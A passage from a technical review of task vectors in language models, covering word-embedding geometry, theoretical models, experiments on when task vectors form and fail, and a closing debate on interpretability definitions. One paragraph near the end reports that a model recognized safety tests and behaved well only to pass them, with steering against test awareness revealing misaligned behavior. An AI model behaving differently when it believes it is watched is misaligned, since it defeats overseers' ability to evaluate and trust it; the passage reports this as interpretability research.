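Swapping the plant branch with the animal branch leaves every distance in this tree unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the patterns in M are contrasts between branches, plus some patterns that depend only on a word's level in the tree. Nava and Wyart prove that broader contrasts have larger eigenvalues. With the exponential curve they fitted to real text, the contrast between plants and animals has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, while "flower" against "tree" and "bird" against "fish" have about 1.8 each. Because the last two eigenvalues are equal, any mixture of those two contrasts is also an eigenvector, so a principal component of real data may mix them.

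The predictions held in word2vec embeddings for many samples of the WordNet tree, and Nava and Wyart report the same pattern in the output vectors of Gemma 2B.

All these derivations give each word a single vector, but a language model's hidden state for a word also depends on the surrounding text. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured such shifts for about 1,000 words by comparing each word's hidden state in a neutral prompt with its state in prompts such as "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of", followed by the word. The individual shifts typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from their average direction. A prompt therefore moves all words partly in the same direction,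 as a task vector would, but each word's shift also has a large component specific to that word.

Hu and colleagues also report that different models represent concepts similarly in context, and that co-occurrence statistics cannot fully account for the similarity. This doesn't contradict the results on months and years, but counts of word pairs are unlikely to fully explain how a prompt full of worked examples changes a hidden state.

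### From word geometry to task vectors

The parallelogram suggests how a task vector could arise. If the difference between a capital's vector and its country's vector is the same for every country, adding that difference to any country's vector gives its capital's vector. This does not work for steps around a circle. In the seasons table, the step from winter to spring is (−1.22, 1.22) in the first two coordinates, and the step from spring to summer is (−1.22, −1.22). The four steps around the year add up to zero, so no single vector can be added to every season's vector to give the next season's. A model could still perform the task if its later layers computed the rotation.

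Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, study the case where addition works. They ask how a transformer could learn to answer a prompt like "Japan Tokyo France Paris China" by adding a task vector to the query's vector. In their model of the data, each task k has two directions, a_k for the task itself and b_k for the specific item. Leaving out noise and irrelevant meanings, the vectors for a query x and its answer y are

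x = 0.1 a_k ± b_k and y = a_k ± b_k, with the same sign in both.

If the sign for "China" is minus, adding a_k to the query gives 1.1 a_k − b_k. When a_k and b_k have the same length, the result has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the right answer, a_k − b_k, and 0.05 with the wrong one, a_k + b_k. The model therefore only has to find a_k from the examples and add it to the query, which the residual stream already carries forward.

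Bu and colleagues prove that a small transformer with softmax attention, normalization and a residual stream can learn this by gradient descent, but whether it does depends on the training data. Training on sentences that mention the task, such as "The capital of China is Beijing", leads the model to retrieve a_k, and its error on prompts of bare word pairs can become arbitrarily small. Training on word pairs fails because the model memorizes features of individual items. The model trained on sentences also generalizes to new tasks whose vectors are positive combinations of the ones it has learned.

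The theory assumes much of the geometry one might want it to explain. All the directions a_k and b_k are perpendicular from the start. Bu and colleagues justify this assumption with earlier findings, including those of Park and colleagues and those in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024). Each task also has only two basic answers, one for each sign of b_k. Bu and colleagues claim the mechanism only for some factual tasks with one-token answers, not for in-context learning in general.

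Little evidence exists on how real task vectors are arranged. In the Markov model of Yan and colleagues, the cosines between the three centered task vectors are −0.41, −0.44 and −0.64. Three perpendicular vectors of equal length would have cosines of −0.5 after centering, so we can learn little from these values about the tasks, which the researchers drew at random. A more informative experiment would use tasks with a known arrangement, such as dice whose probabilities change gradually around a cycle, to test whether their vectors form a circle. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* came close to this with an eight-state variable whose states lay on a ring in the model.

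### When do task vectors form?

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch to find out when task vectors appear. (This is a different group from Yan and colleagues.) They define a task vector by its performance. Let τ be a hidden state that the model M produces on examples of a task f, without seeing the query x. The score of τ is

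loss(f(x), M(x; τ)),

where M(x; τ) is the model's answer to the query alone with τ inserted. A task vector has formed if this loss is close to the loss with examples in the prompt and lower than the loss with neither. The definition makes the standard of success explicit, but it does not specify how close is close enough. It also inherits the problem that many different vectors can pass the same test.

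In the main experiment, each task was a list of six weights, and the model had to predict the weighted sum of six inputs. The transformer had three layers and was trained on 76.8 million prompts. With an inserted vector, its mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. Worked examples gave an even lower error, so the vector captured much of the task but not all.

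This happened only with one prompt format, in which inputs and outputs alternated after a special opening token. When Yang and colleagues placed a separator between each input and output, like the arrow Hendel and colleagues used, they found no sign of a task vector. They suspect that pretrained language models use the arrow because they have already learned its meaning, whereas a model trained from scratch on a fixed format does not need it.

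Depth also affected task vectors, which were clearest in models of moderate depth. In deeper models, the information about the task seemed to spread over several layers. In models with eight layers, inserting a vector gave nearly random answers even though the models could learn from examples. In some models, the vector worked best after about four examples, when accuracy was leveling off, and worse after more. The best layer also depended on the task: it was the second of three for weighted sums, but the third of six when the output was the sine of such a sum.

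The training data alone therefore do not determine whether a usable task vector exists at one layer and position. Models of different depths can learn the same family of tasks but store the result differently. The pattern with more examples also complicates the data-based definition, which takes the average hidden state on very long sequences. If a vector disperses as the context grows, that average could miss the point where the model represented the task most compactly.

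Yang and colleagues then changed the training objective so that a task vector would form at a layer of their choice:

total loss = loss with examples + loss with the query alone and τ inserted.

In eight-layer models, the inserted vector now worked almost as well as the examples, unless the chosen layer was among the first. Accuracy with examples stayed about the same. The new models also did as well or better on some unfamiliar prompts, particularly when the task changed partway through. The extra loss also improved learning from examples on artificial text from the five concepts Xie and colleagues used, including when a tenth of the tokens in the examples were random.

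This shows that a compact task vector can be useful to a model, and that ordinary training doesn't always produce one. Bu and colleagues proved that training on word pairs fails, while Yang and colleagues found task vectors after training on input–output pairs. These results are compatible because the two groups used different architectures and tasks, but neither gives a general rule about training data.

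### From a few tasks to many

A model that has memorized its training tasks can identify the current one and reuse what it learned, but this does not help with a task that was not in the training data. Raventós and colleagues reported in 2023 that, for linear regression, models switch from memorizing the training tasks to learning new ones from context when task diversity passes a threshold. Yan and colleagues examined how this change affects hidden states.

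They trained models on three major tasks, which together supplied 90% of the sequences, and a pool of up to 1,024 minor tasks, which shared the other 10%. They then compared each model's predictions with two ideal strategies. Retrieval computes the posterior over the training tasks only. Extrapolation assumes that the task could be any of those the researchers might have drawn. For dice, extrapolation reduces to counting:

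P(next roll is a) = (n_a + 1) / (t + 6),

where n_a is the number of times face a has appeared in t rolls. After four sixes in ten rolls, the predicted chance of another six is 5/16, or 31%. This works for any die, including one that the model has never encountered.

With few minor tasks, the models were closer to retrieval, and with many, they were closer to extrapolation. Adding minor tasks also left less data for each, because they all shared the same 10% of the data. To separate the two factors, Yan and colleagues ran a second series on Markov chains in which each minor task kept a fixed share. The table gives the logarithm of the ratio of a model's distance from retrieval to its distance from extrapolation. Negative numbers mean the model is closer to retrieval.

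| Number of minor tasks | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All minor tasks share 10% of the data | −4.15 | −2.99 | −1.45 | 0.90 | 2.99 |
| Each minor task keeps a fixed share | −1.28 | −1.63 | −1.45 | −0.56 | not possible |

In the first series, the transition comes at about 150 minor tasks. In the second, the models keep using retrieval up to 256 tasks. Yan and colleagues conclude that the shrinking amount of data per task, not the number of tasks, drives the transition. Model size only shifts the transition point, from about 30 minor tasks with 32-dimensional hidden states to about 390 with 512 dimensions.

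The effect of longer training, which gives every task more data, supports this conclusion. In a related set of Markov models, increasing training from 30,000 to 100,000 steps multiplied the number of tasks at the transition by about 2.3. Yan and colleagues connect this to Carroll and colleagues' finding that a general solution can appear during training and later be replaced by memorization.

But the second series does not rule out a separate effect of the number of tasks. It could not include 1,024 minor tasks, because at the fixed share per task they would need 160% of the data. The closest possible run gave them 80%, half the fixed share per task, and the result rose from −0.56 to 1.75. Halving the data per task is unlikely to explain that rise alone. In the first series, each doubling of the number of tasks also halved the data per task, and between 64 and 256 tasks this raised the result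 by only about 1.2. The fixed-share runs also reduced the major tasks' share of the data, from 90% to 60% with 256 minor tasks.

### Why unseen tasks need more dimensions

The three major task vectors span a plane, but six-sided dice can vary in five independent ways, since their six probabilities must add up to one. Yan and colleagues therefore argue that a model cannot represent all dice within the plane.

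Suppose we choose as many dice as possible while keeping a minimum distance between them, so that each needs noticeably different predictions. Halving that distance makes room for about 2⁵ = 32 times as many dice. If the model represents them all in a plane, halving the spacing there makes room for only 2² = 4 times as many. As we keep halving, the dice eventually no longer fit, and the model must move some hidden states out of the plane, make worse predictions, or let its predictions change very sharply with small changes in the hidden state.

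The simplified form of the theorem gives a lower bound on how far from the task subspace at least one hidden state must lie:

distance ≥ (c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1).

Here d is the number of independent ways the predictions vary, k is the dimension of the task subspace, and δ is the largest prediction error. L limits how quickly the predictions change as the hidden state moves, C is the spread of the hidden states, and c depends on how much the predictions differ between nearby tasks. The second term shrinks rapidly as d/k grows, so the distance is positive if the predictions are accurate enough.

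For the dice, however, this version of the bound is always negative, so it rules out nothing. Accurate predictions for different dice require the hidden states to have a spread C of at least (8c − 2δ)/L, and with d = 5 and k = 2, a spread that large makes the second term outweigh the first. The bound can be positive only if d is more than about three times k. The full theorem lets us choose the spacing between tasks and can give a positive distance for dice under favorable conditions. Even so, the packing argument is more convincing for large families of tasks than for the small models in these experiments.

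Yan and colleagues also cite Markov chains with longer memories as support. When the next token depended on the last one, two or three tokens, the transition to extrapolation came at about 360, 70 and 10 minor tasks. This fits the idea that richer families stop fitting in the task subspace at a smaller number of tasks. But longer memories also make each task harder to memorize, because its table of probabilities grows from 56 independent numbers to 448 and then 3,584. That difficulty could produce the same trend without any geometric constraint.

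The theorem does not imply that the new directions are perpendicular to the task subspace, since a hidden state can leave that subspace at any angle. Yan and colleagues therefore treat perpendicularity as a separate hypothesis. They suggest that training favors it because later layers use positions in the task subspace as probabilities of known tasks, and information about an unseen task would interfere with this if it lay in the same subspace.

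### Are the directions for unseen tasks perpendicular?

In models with many minor tasks, hidden states for unseen tasks moved away from the plane of the major tasks during training, until almost none of their variation lay in that plane. With few minor tasks, much of the variation stayed in the plane. As with cosines between task vectors, near-perpendicularity here means little without a baseline, because random directions in 128 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular too.

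In a Markov model with 1,024 minor tasks, Yan and colleagues searched for the two directions whose removal most damaged predictions on unseen tasks, without restricting where those directions could lie. They measured the overlap between the plane spanned by these directions and the task plane as the average squared cosine of the angles between the two planes. Two random planes have an average overlap of 2/128, or about 0.016. The measured overlap was 0.08 to 0.14 early in training and later fell to between 0.014 and 0.026. Because the final overlap is close to that of random planes, the evidence for a learned separation is the drop from well above chance, together with the effect on predictions.

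The result also depends on which directions we look for. When the researchers looked for directions from which a linear map could recover the transition frequencies of unseen tasks, they found a subspace that contained nearly the whole task plane at layer 2. Those frequencies predicted a hidden state's position in the task plane with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for its position along random directions outside the plane. The plane apparently encodes which major tasks an unseen task resembles. So it contains information about unseen tasks, but the directions that matter most for predicting them lie elsewhere. The same gap between what can be decoded and what the model uses complicated the steering experiments.

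### Removing each subspace

To test whether the two kinds of task depend on different directions, Yan and colleagues suppressed each subspace in turn. The first was the task plane. They found the second by searching for a small subspace, perpendicular to the task vectors and to most of the token directions, whose suppression most hurt performance on minor tasks. They used minor tasks because a model trained on a thousand of them cannot memorize each one and handles them much like unseen tasks. The search used no data from the major tasks.

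The table shows the damage as a share of what the model gains from context. At 100%, the context no longer helps at all.

| Data | Task plane: major tasks | Task plane: unseen tasks | Other subspace: major tasks | Other subspace: unseen tasks | Random directions: unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% | 3% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% | 3% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% | 2% |

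Each intervention mainly harms one kind of task, which is good evidence that the models use different directions for the two kinds. The pattern appeared again for dice and Markov chains with new random seeds and the layers fixed in advance, although the damage to major tasks on dice was smaller, at 177%. The pattern holds only in the middle layers. In the last layers, both kinds of task affect the same next-token prediction, and suppressing either subspace harms both.

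Some of the percentages exceed 100% because the interventions do more than remove a component. The formula is

h′ = h − γPh,

where P keeps the part of the hidden state h that lies in the chosen subspace. Ordinary removal would use γ = 1, but Yan and colleagues used values from 1.5 to 2.5. With γ = 2.5, the component reappears at one and a half times its size and points in the opposite direction. In the task plane this may amount to strong evidence for the wrong task, which is worse than no evidence. The size of the regression effect is also uncertain, because a more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives 130–175% for unseen tasks at the layers where the main result is 85%.

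Random directions are a fairly weak control because most of them carry little of the variation in the hidden states. Suppressing the directions of greatest variation outside the task plane would be a stronger control. The evidence that the second subspace is naturally perpendicular to the first comes from the unrestricted search, since the search in this experiment allowed only perpendicular subspaces.

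Yan and colleagues also examined what the second subspace contains. In the dice model, it increasingly reflects how often each face has appeared, and by the last layer these frequencies alone explain 88% of its variation. In the Markov model, the frequencies of the tokens that have followed the current one explain 75% at the last layer, but simple statistics explain almost nothing in the first three layers. In regression, it mainly encodes the predicted output for the current input, rather than the weights that define the task.

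For dice, the face frequencies estimate the probabilities that define the task, so the second subspace also represents the task, as a point in a continuous range of possible dice instead of a mixture of known ones. A definition that assigns one vector to each training task describes only the mixture. To cover unseen dice, it would need to map every possible set of probabilities to a position in hidden-state space, and to specify what kind of data, and how much, a model needs before such a map exists.

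## Which tasks cannot be captured by a single vector?

A single vector often fails when a task combines a rule with its reverse, such as changing lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase letters to lowercase. It also tends to fail on counting and on prompts that ask for several unrelated answers. Models can often do these tasks from examples, so the limitation comes from the vector rather than the model. The data-based definition can fail for a different reason, when a model cannot replace a long context with a short summary as the definition assumes.

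### One vector as one example

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong and colleagues propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single worked example, which the model forms as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. They call this conjecture "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" in the ICLR 2026 conference version. They derive it for a simplified transformer with linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns attention scores into weights.

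In their data, each task is a random matrix W, and each example is a pair of vectors x_i and y_i = Wx_i. Suppose first that each pair shares one position in the prompt. Earlier work had shown that one layer of linear attention can then answer a query x with

ŷ = W′x, where W′ ∝ Σ y_i x_iᵀ, summed over the examples.

This is one step of gradient descent on the regression problem. It works because y_i x_iᵀ = W x_i x_iᵀ, and the average of x_i x_iᵀ is the identity matrix when the inputs' coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one. With many examples, W′ is therefore close to a multiple of W.

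Real prompts put the input, the arrow and the answer at separate positions. Dong and colleagues represent each arrow by a vector of zeros and look for weights at which the gradient of the training loss vanishes. With the weights they find, the first layer joins each input to its answer. It also fills each arrow's position with a mixture of the examples, which, apart from scale factors, is

(x̄, ȳ) = (Σ β_i x_i, Σ β_i y_i).

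The mixture has the same form as an example, and it is a correct example of the task because Wx̄ = ȳ. If a researcher copies it into a prompt that contains only a query, the later layers have one example to use, and the formula becomes W′ ∝ ȳx̄ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so it maps every query to a multiple of ȳ.

The theorem covers a restricted family of weights and does not prove that training produces them, although the weights of trained models closely matched the predicted pattern. It also does not explain why a model would store mixtures at the arrows, since arrows did not improve the trained models' predictions. Dong and colleagues prove that the mixtures are useful as backups if training randomly deletes tokens. Not all language models are trained this way, and the suggestion that position encodings and normalization have a similar effect is more speculative.

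### A rule and its reverse

To test the conjecture, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their reverses. For example, the correct completion of the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d". They proved that a rank-one matrix can swap two nonzero vectors x and y only if y = x or y = −x.

The proof is short. Any rank-one matrix has the form W = abᵀ, so Wx = (b·x)a is a multiple of a. If y = Wx and x = Wy, then x and y are both multiples of a, and y = cx for some number c. It follows that

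x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x,

so c is 1 or −1. Conversely, the matrix xxᵀ/‖x‖² works when y = x, and its negative works when y = −x.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama-7B with ten examples in the prompt, followed by its accuracy with only a task vector.

| Task | Forward | Reverse | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
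| English to Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| Present to "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| Present to past tense | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 |

Switching letters between uppercase and lowercase gives the clearest result, because the model makes no errors when it has examples. With the vector, it can find the right letter but cannot tell which case to use. A single example that mixes both directions could have this effect. Let x and y be perpendicular unit vectors for "a" and "A". Mixing "a → A" and "A → a" equally gives x + y as both the input and the answer. The resulting matrix maps both x and y to x + y, which favors neither case.

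The other combined tasks are harder to interpret because the examples also work less well on them. For present and past tense, accuracy with examples falls from 0.98 and 0.99 on the one-way tasks to 0.52 on the combined task, so the vector's 0.33 partly reflects the model's difficulty with mixed prompts. Still, on the eight combined tasks that Dong and colleagues tested, the vector reaches only 51% to 67% of the accuracy achieved with examples, compared with at least 84% on all but one of the one-way tasks.

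Copying and antonyms are the exceptions. Dong and colleagues match them to the two cases the proposition allows, y = x for copying and y = −x for antonyms.

### Does rank explain the failures?

Taken literally, the rank-one argument rules out too much. A rank-one matrix maps every query to a multiple of the same vector, so it could not produce 26 different uppercase letters, even in the one-way task, where the task vector reached 91%. It could not copy 26 independent letters either, because the proposition covers only one pair at a time. Adding layers to the linear model would not help, because they can only rescale and add the answers in the prompt, and this prompt contains only one answer. Llama-7B must therefore already be able to change a letter's case, and the vector selects this ability rather than supplying it. The experiment that inserted vectors into linear transformers could not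 show this problem because all its test tasks had rank one.

The proposition is also stricter than necessary for a language model, which only has to give the right answer the highest score. If we mix the two letter examples with weights 1 and −1, the input is x − y and the answer is y − x. The resulting matrix turns x into y − x, which scores y above x, and turns y into x − y, which scores x above y. The highest-scoring answer is therefore right in both cases, even though the outputs are not exact.

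A simpler explanation is that copying and antonyms each follow one rule for all inputs, while the other combined tasks require the model to recognize the kind of input and choose between two rules. A blend of "make uppercase" and "make lowercase" would give the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. This explanation also predicts both exceptions, and it does not assume that Llama represents "happy" and "sad" as opposite vectors. To test it, researchers could combine two unrelated rules, such as giving the capital city of a country and the past tense of a verb. If the vector failed there too, the need to choose between rules would explain the failures better than the swapping of pairs.

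Adding one fixed vector cannot swap two different vectors either. As with the circle of seasons, adding it repeatedly would have to lead back to the starting point, which only happens if the vector is zero. One workaround is to use a different vector for each input. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, computed the difference between the "previous" and "next" operations separately for each of 16 numbers, then added it to the hidden state for a corresponding letter. This moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answer from the next letter toward the previous one. Only one of the 36 combinations of wording, domains and operations passed the test, so there is little evidence that the method works generally.

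### How many examples is a vector worth?

Dong and colleagues also measured Llama-13B's accuracy with different numbers of real examples, which allows a direct check of the claim that a vector acts as one example. They extracted each vector from ten examples.

| Task type | Vector alone | 1 example | 2 examples | 3 examples | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 69% | 70% | 79% | 86% | 85% |
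| Algorithmic | 86% | 74% | 85% | 88% | 88% |
| Translation | 74% | 58% | 76% | 80% | 83% |
| Linguistic | 85% | 56% | 77% | 84% | 89% |
| Combined with reverse | 51% | 45% | 56% | 62% | 67% |

The vector helps about as much as one real example on knowledge tasks and about as much as three on linguistic tasks, so it cannot be equivalent to a typical example. A "representative" example distilled from ten others could help more than any of them. That possibility is compatible with the conjecture but makes it harder to refute.

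If each vector acts as an example, inserting several should help with harder tasks. Dong and colleagues placed a separate vector at every arrow in prompts that also contained real examples. With four examples, accuracy on the combined tasks was 67% without vectors, 70% with one vector at the last arrow and 73% with vectors at all five arrows. In Pythia-12B, the figures were 58%, 59% and 60%.

These gains are small, even though in the linear model two different mixtures are enough to produce the rank-two matrix that swaps a pair. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the fact that each token in a language model can use only earlier tokens. The last arrow is therefore the only one that can use the whole prompt, and the model relies on it most.

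### Brackets without a fixed memory span

The data-based definition can fail for a different reason. Its property P0 requires the task and the current token to determine the hidden state in long contexts, but Yan and colleagues constructed data for which this is a poor description.

Each task is one of the 16,796 strings of 20 brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. A training sequence has 192 tokens, mostly random digits from 0 to 5, but each position has a 25% chance of containing the next bracket of the string. For a string that begins "(()", the sequence might begin "3 ( 0 5 ( 2 )". To predict the next bracket, a model has to track how far the string has progressed. Any number of digits can separate two brackets, so no window of recent tokens is always long enough.

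Yan and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on these sequences and examined its hidden states at the brackets. After accounting for the task and the last three brackets, they found that the unexplained share of the variance was nearly 100% where a bracket had to match a distant one, and close to zero elsewhere.

They then tested whether the model keeps a running count of unmatched opening brackets. This count left 58% to 84% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, whereas the full list of brackets so far left only 2% to 4%. After seven brackets, there are 35 possible lists but only four possible counts. A classifier using only two dimensions of the final hidden state identified the correct list 98.6% of the time, so the model had evidently stored the full list and not only the count.

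The variance results are hard to reconcile. The task and the number of brackets so far determine the list of brackets, so accounting for the task at a given bracket should explain at least as much variance as accounting for the list, which left almost nothing unexplained. The spikes near 100% must come from a different comparison, or from positions outside the second test's range of 7 to 18 brackets.

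A model that stores the full list also hasn't necessarily failed to summarize the context. If all 16,796 strings were equally common in training, the number of brackets so far and the unmatched count would be enough to predict the next bracket. But if training used only a small set, such as the 64 strings in the second variance test, two lists with the same count could belong to different strings and require different predictions. An ideal observer would have to distinguish them, and the list would determine the posterior over tasks.

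Yan and colleagues conclude that task vectors do not exist beyond this boundary, but a narrower conclusion seems safer. Their definition uses the limit of long sequences, whereas each bracket string is complete after about 80 tokens on average and is followed only by random digits. The failure occurs earlier, before the string is complete. A definition could describe that stage by replacing the current token with the position in the bracket string, which has only 21 possible values. It might then need a separate vector for each combination of task and position, rather than one per task.

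### Memory of a fixed length

In a Markov chain of order w, the next token depends only on the last w tokens, so a window of that length is always sufficient. Yan and colleagues tested chains up to order 10, using a vocabulary of two tokens for the highest orders. The table shows how much of the variance in layer 3 remained unexplained at the end of the sequences.

| Order w | Task and current token | Task and last w tokens | Interaction, using last w tokens |
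|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 24% |
| 3 | 48% | 18% | 20% |
| 5 | 65% | 17% | 20% |
| 7 | 83% | 16% | 3% |
| 10 | 90% | 8% | 0.5% |

A description that uses only the current token gets steadily worse as the memory grows. One that uses the matching window is about as good for orders 3 to 7 as for order 1. The result for order 10 probably looks better than it should, because there are 1,024 possible windows and perhaps only about one sequence for each. P1, the requirement that the task and the window make separate contributions, holds only roughly at the lower orders, where the interaction is 20% or more.

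Yan and colleagues tested P3, the match between the weights and the posterior, only up to order 3. The average distance between them was 0.12 to 0.13 at every order, compared with 0.66 for random weights. At order 3, the best match came one layer deeper, possibly because collecting the relevant statistics takes more computation.

A finite memory is therefore enough in principle, but the window it needs can become impractical. With eight tokens and order 4, there are 4,096 possible windows, and a sequence of 192 tokens is too short to show what usually follows each one. Yan and colleagues leave open which kinds of natural text have a compact summary of the task.

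### Just before the answer

A further difficulty is that tokens in different positions in a language-model prompt have different roles. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied prompts with questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:". They copied hidden states from five places in each example: the "Q", the colon after it, the line break before the answer, the "A", and the colon after that. They then inserted each hidden state at the corresponding place in a prompt without examples.

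In Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, only the vector taken from the last colon reliably made the model perform the task. Vectors from the other positions gave accuracy close to zero on most tasks. Yet a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained almost perfectly from any of the five positions. The classifier also did well on nine tasks that rearranged the same kinds of word lists, so differences in wording do not fully explain its accuracy.

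Vectors inserted at the other tokens, such as "Q", might have failed only because later tokens did not retrieve them. To check this, Li and colleagues also moved hidden states from those tokens to the last colon. The state from the colon after "Q" then restored some tasks, although that colon comes before the question. So some information that can drive the task is present earlier, but the vector is most effective just before the answer. A definition that averages over every position in a prompt would mix tokens where the vector works with tokens where it does not.

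More examples usually produced better vectors, except on two of the 14 tasks, which were counting the colors and counting the fruits in a list of three words ("snake, gold, indigo" has two colors). On these tasks, even with 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave in all three Gemma models. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which one vector cannot restore. Qwen3 models also did badly on counting, but they did badly on English-to-French translation and on choosing the first of five words too, so difficulty with intermediate results cannot explain every failure.

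### Tasks with several answers

A vector that works for one answer may not work for a longer one. Li and colleagues tested tasks that repeat one operation, such as giving the antonyms of "fall, everybody, intact", and tasks that combine different operations. For "upper, Greece, artists", the right output was "lower, Athens, artistes", which combines an antonym, a capital and a French translation.

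The vector from the last colon supported the whole output on some repeated tasks and list operations, but only the first answer on the combined tasks. The information for later answers appeared at the commas before them. Replacing the hidden state at a comma with one from the same comma in a prompt with examples raised accuracy on the next answer to between 20% and 46%, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% for the vector from the colon. The comma's vector had almost no effect on the answers after that, so each vector seems to cover one part of the task.

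Accuracy was still lower than for the same operations on their own, and Li and colleagues suggest that a later answer needs information from both the colon and the comma. The colon's vector reflects the larger task to some extent. Vectors for antonyms alone and for antonyms as the first part of a combined task were close together but distinguishable, though the different words in the prompts may partly explain the difference.

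Function vectors showed the same pattern in Qwen3. But all of these tests inserted vectors at a single layer, so they cannot rule out a representation of the whole task that is spread over several layers. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on a larger and more varied set of 3,096 tasks, and also found that complex tasks rely on several vectors, each specific to a subtask.

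Some complex tasks can still be captured by a single vector. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) studied visual reasoning in models that process both images and text, and found that the vector for a complex task was approximately the sum of its subtasks' vectors. This need not contradict the results on commas. A model may have to use several operations together to produce one answer, but it can prepare them one at a time when it produces a list of unrelated answers.

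### A synthetic example or an average?

Dong and colleagues describe a task vector as a synthetic example, whereas Yan and colleagues define it as the average hidden state for a task minus the average over all tasks. These are different objects in the linear-attention model. The inputs in that model average zero, so the mixtures x̄ and ȳ also average zero over many prompts for the same task. Yan and colleagues' definition would therefore assign every task the zero vector, even though the mixture from each prompt is a usable example.

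A model could instead store the products y_i x_iᵀ. Their average over many examples is W, so a hidden state that contained them would converge to a value that identifies the task. The two accounts conflict if both are meant to describe the same hidden state, because a mixture of examples, unlike an estimate of the task, keeps changing from prompt to prompt.

In their experiments with artificial data, Dong and colleagues draw a new matrix for every prompt, so the model has no fixed list of tasks to memorize. Yan and colleagues instead train models on a few recurring tasks and examine layers late enough for the model to have identified the current one. Their regression models also received inputs that average zero, yet the task vectors were informative enough to steer predictions, so those models must have stored more than a weighted sum of examples.

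The accounts differ less for word tasks in pretrained models, where the inputs and answers do not average to zero. A mixture of country-and-capital examples would combine something like an average country and an average capital, and both would remain after averaging over prompts. Dong and colleagues use this to explain why converting a task vector into tokens often gives possible answers, such as "Paris" in the 2023 experiment.

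But a mixture of words cannot be the whole explanation. Antonym and synonym tasks on adjectives both pair adjectives with adjectives, so their mixtures would be almost identical. The model must also combine information about the relation within each pair. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* supports this. It finds that each example contributes a small task signal, that these signals approximately add up, and that the model gives more weight to clearer examples. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also explains in-context learning as the aggregation of information. If models add up signals about the task, the vector from one prompt is a noisy estimate of the task's average, and both accounts are partly right.

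Li and colleagues' measurements give mixed support for the idea that vectors settle on an average. As the number of examples increased, vectors for the same task generally varied less from prompt to prompt in Gemma 3, but in some Qwen3 models they varied more and also became longer. The model's mistakes could provide a more direct test. If a vector works as a synthetic example, wrong answers should tend to resemble the answers in the prompt that produced it, whereas the choice of examples should have little effect on the mistakes if the vector works as a task average.

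## Does interpretability need a formal definition of task vectors?

Researchers can use a task vector to change a model's output without a formal definition, as long as they check the output directly. They need a stricter definition to conclude from the absence of a vector that a model is not pursuing a task, or to assume that a finding about one model holds for another. People disagree about the need for a formal definition partly because they have different uses in mind.

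### Judging methods by results

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why they stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now judge research by "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for a larger goal, such as catching a model that secretly works against its developers. They dislike "overly constraining definitions" and note that researchers have not agreed on what mechanistic interpretability is.

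Their main example is a steering experiment. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, the rate was zero because the model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers then raised the rate to about 8% by subtracting a vector for awareness of being tested, and they did not need a theory of what such a vector is to do so.

Nanda and colleagues also describe a failure. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into a few active directions from a very large set. They could precisely measure progress by the error in reconstructing hidden states at a given level of sparsity, but they could not learn from a lower error what the method was good for. They learned more by testing a concrete prediction, that classifiers built on these directions would work better on unfamiliar data.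 The prediction turned out to be mostly false. Work on task vectors could fail in the same way if researchers proved theorems about a well-defined object that never helped anyone predict or control a model.

This position leaves room for theory. Nanda and colleagues accept any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task if the understanding it tests serves a larger goal. The mixture experiment of Yan and colleagues fits this description well, since it tested a prediction of the whole output distribution for each inserted mixture. That prediction came from a formal definition. One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their theories around expected benefits. Nanda and colleagues accept that basic science may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but think that interpretability already has more basic science than the value of such work justifies.

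The history of temperature supports both answers. People used thermometers successfully long before physicists could define temperature. But thermometers filled with different liquids disagree slightly between their calibration points, and comparing readings could not settle which one was right. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Function vectors and the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues are like two of those thermometers, in that so far there is no common standard for comparing them.

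### What goes wrong without foundations

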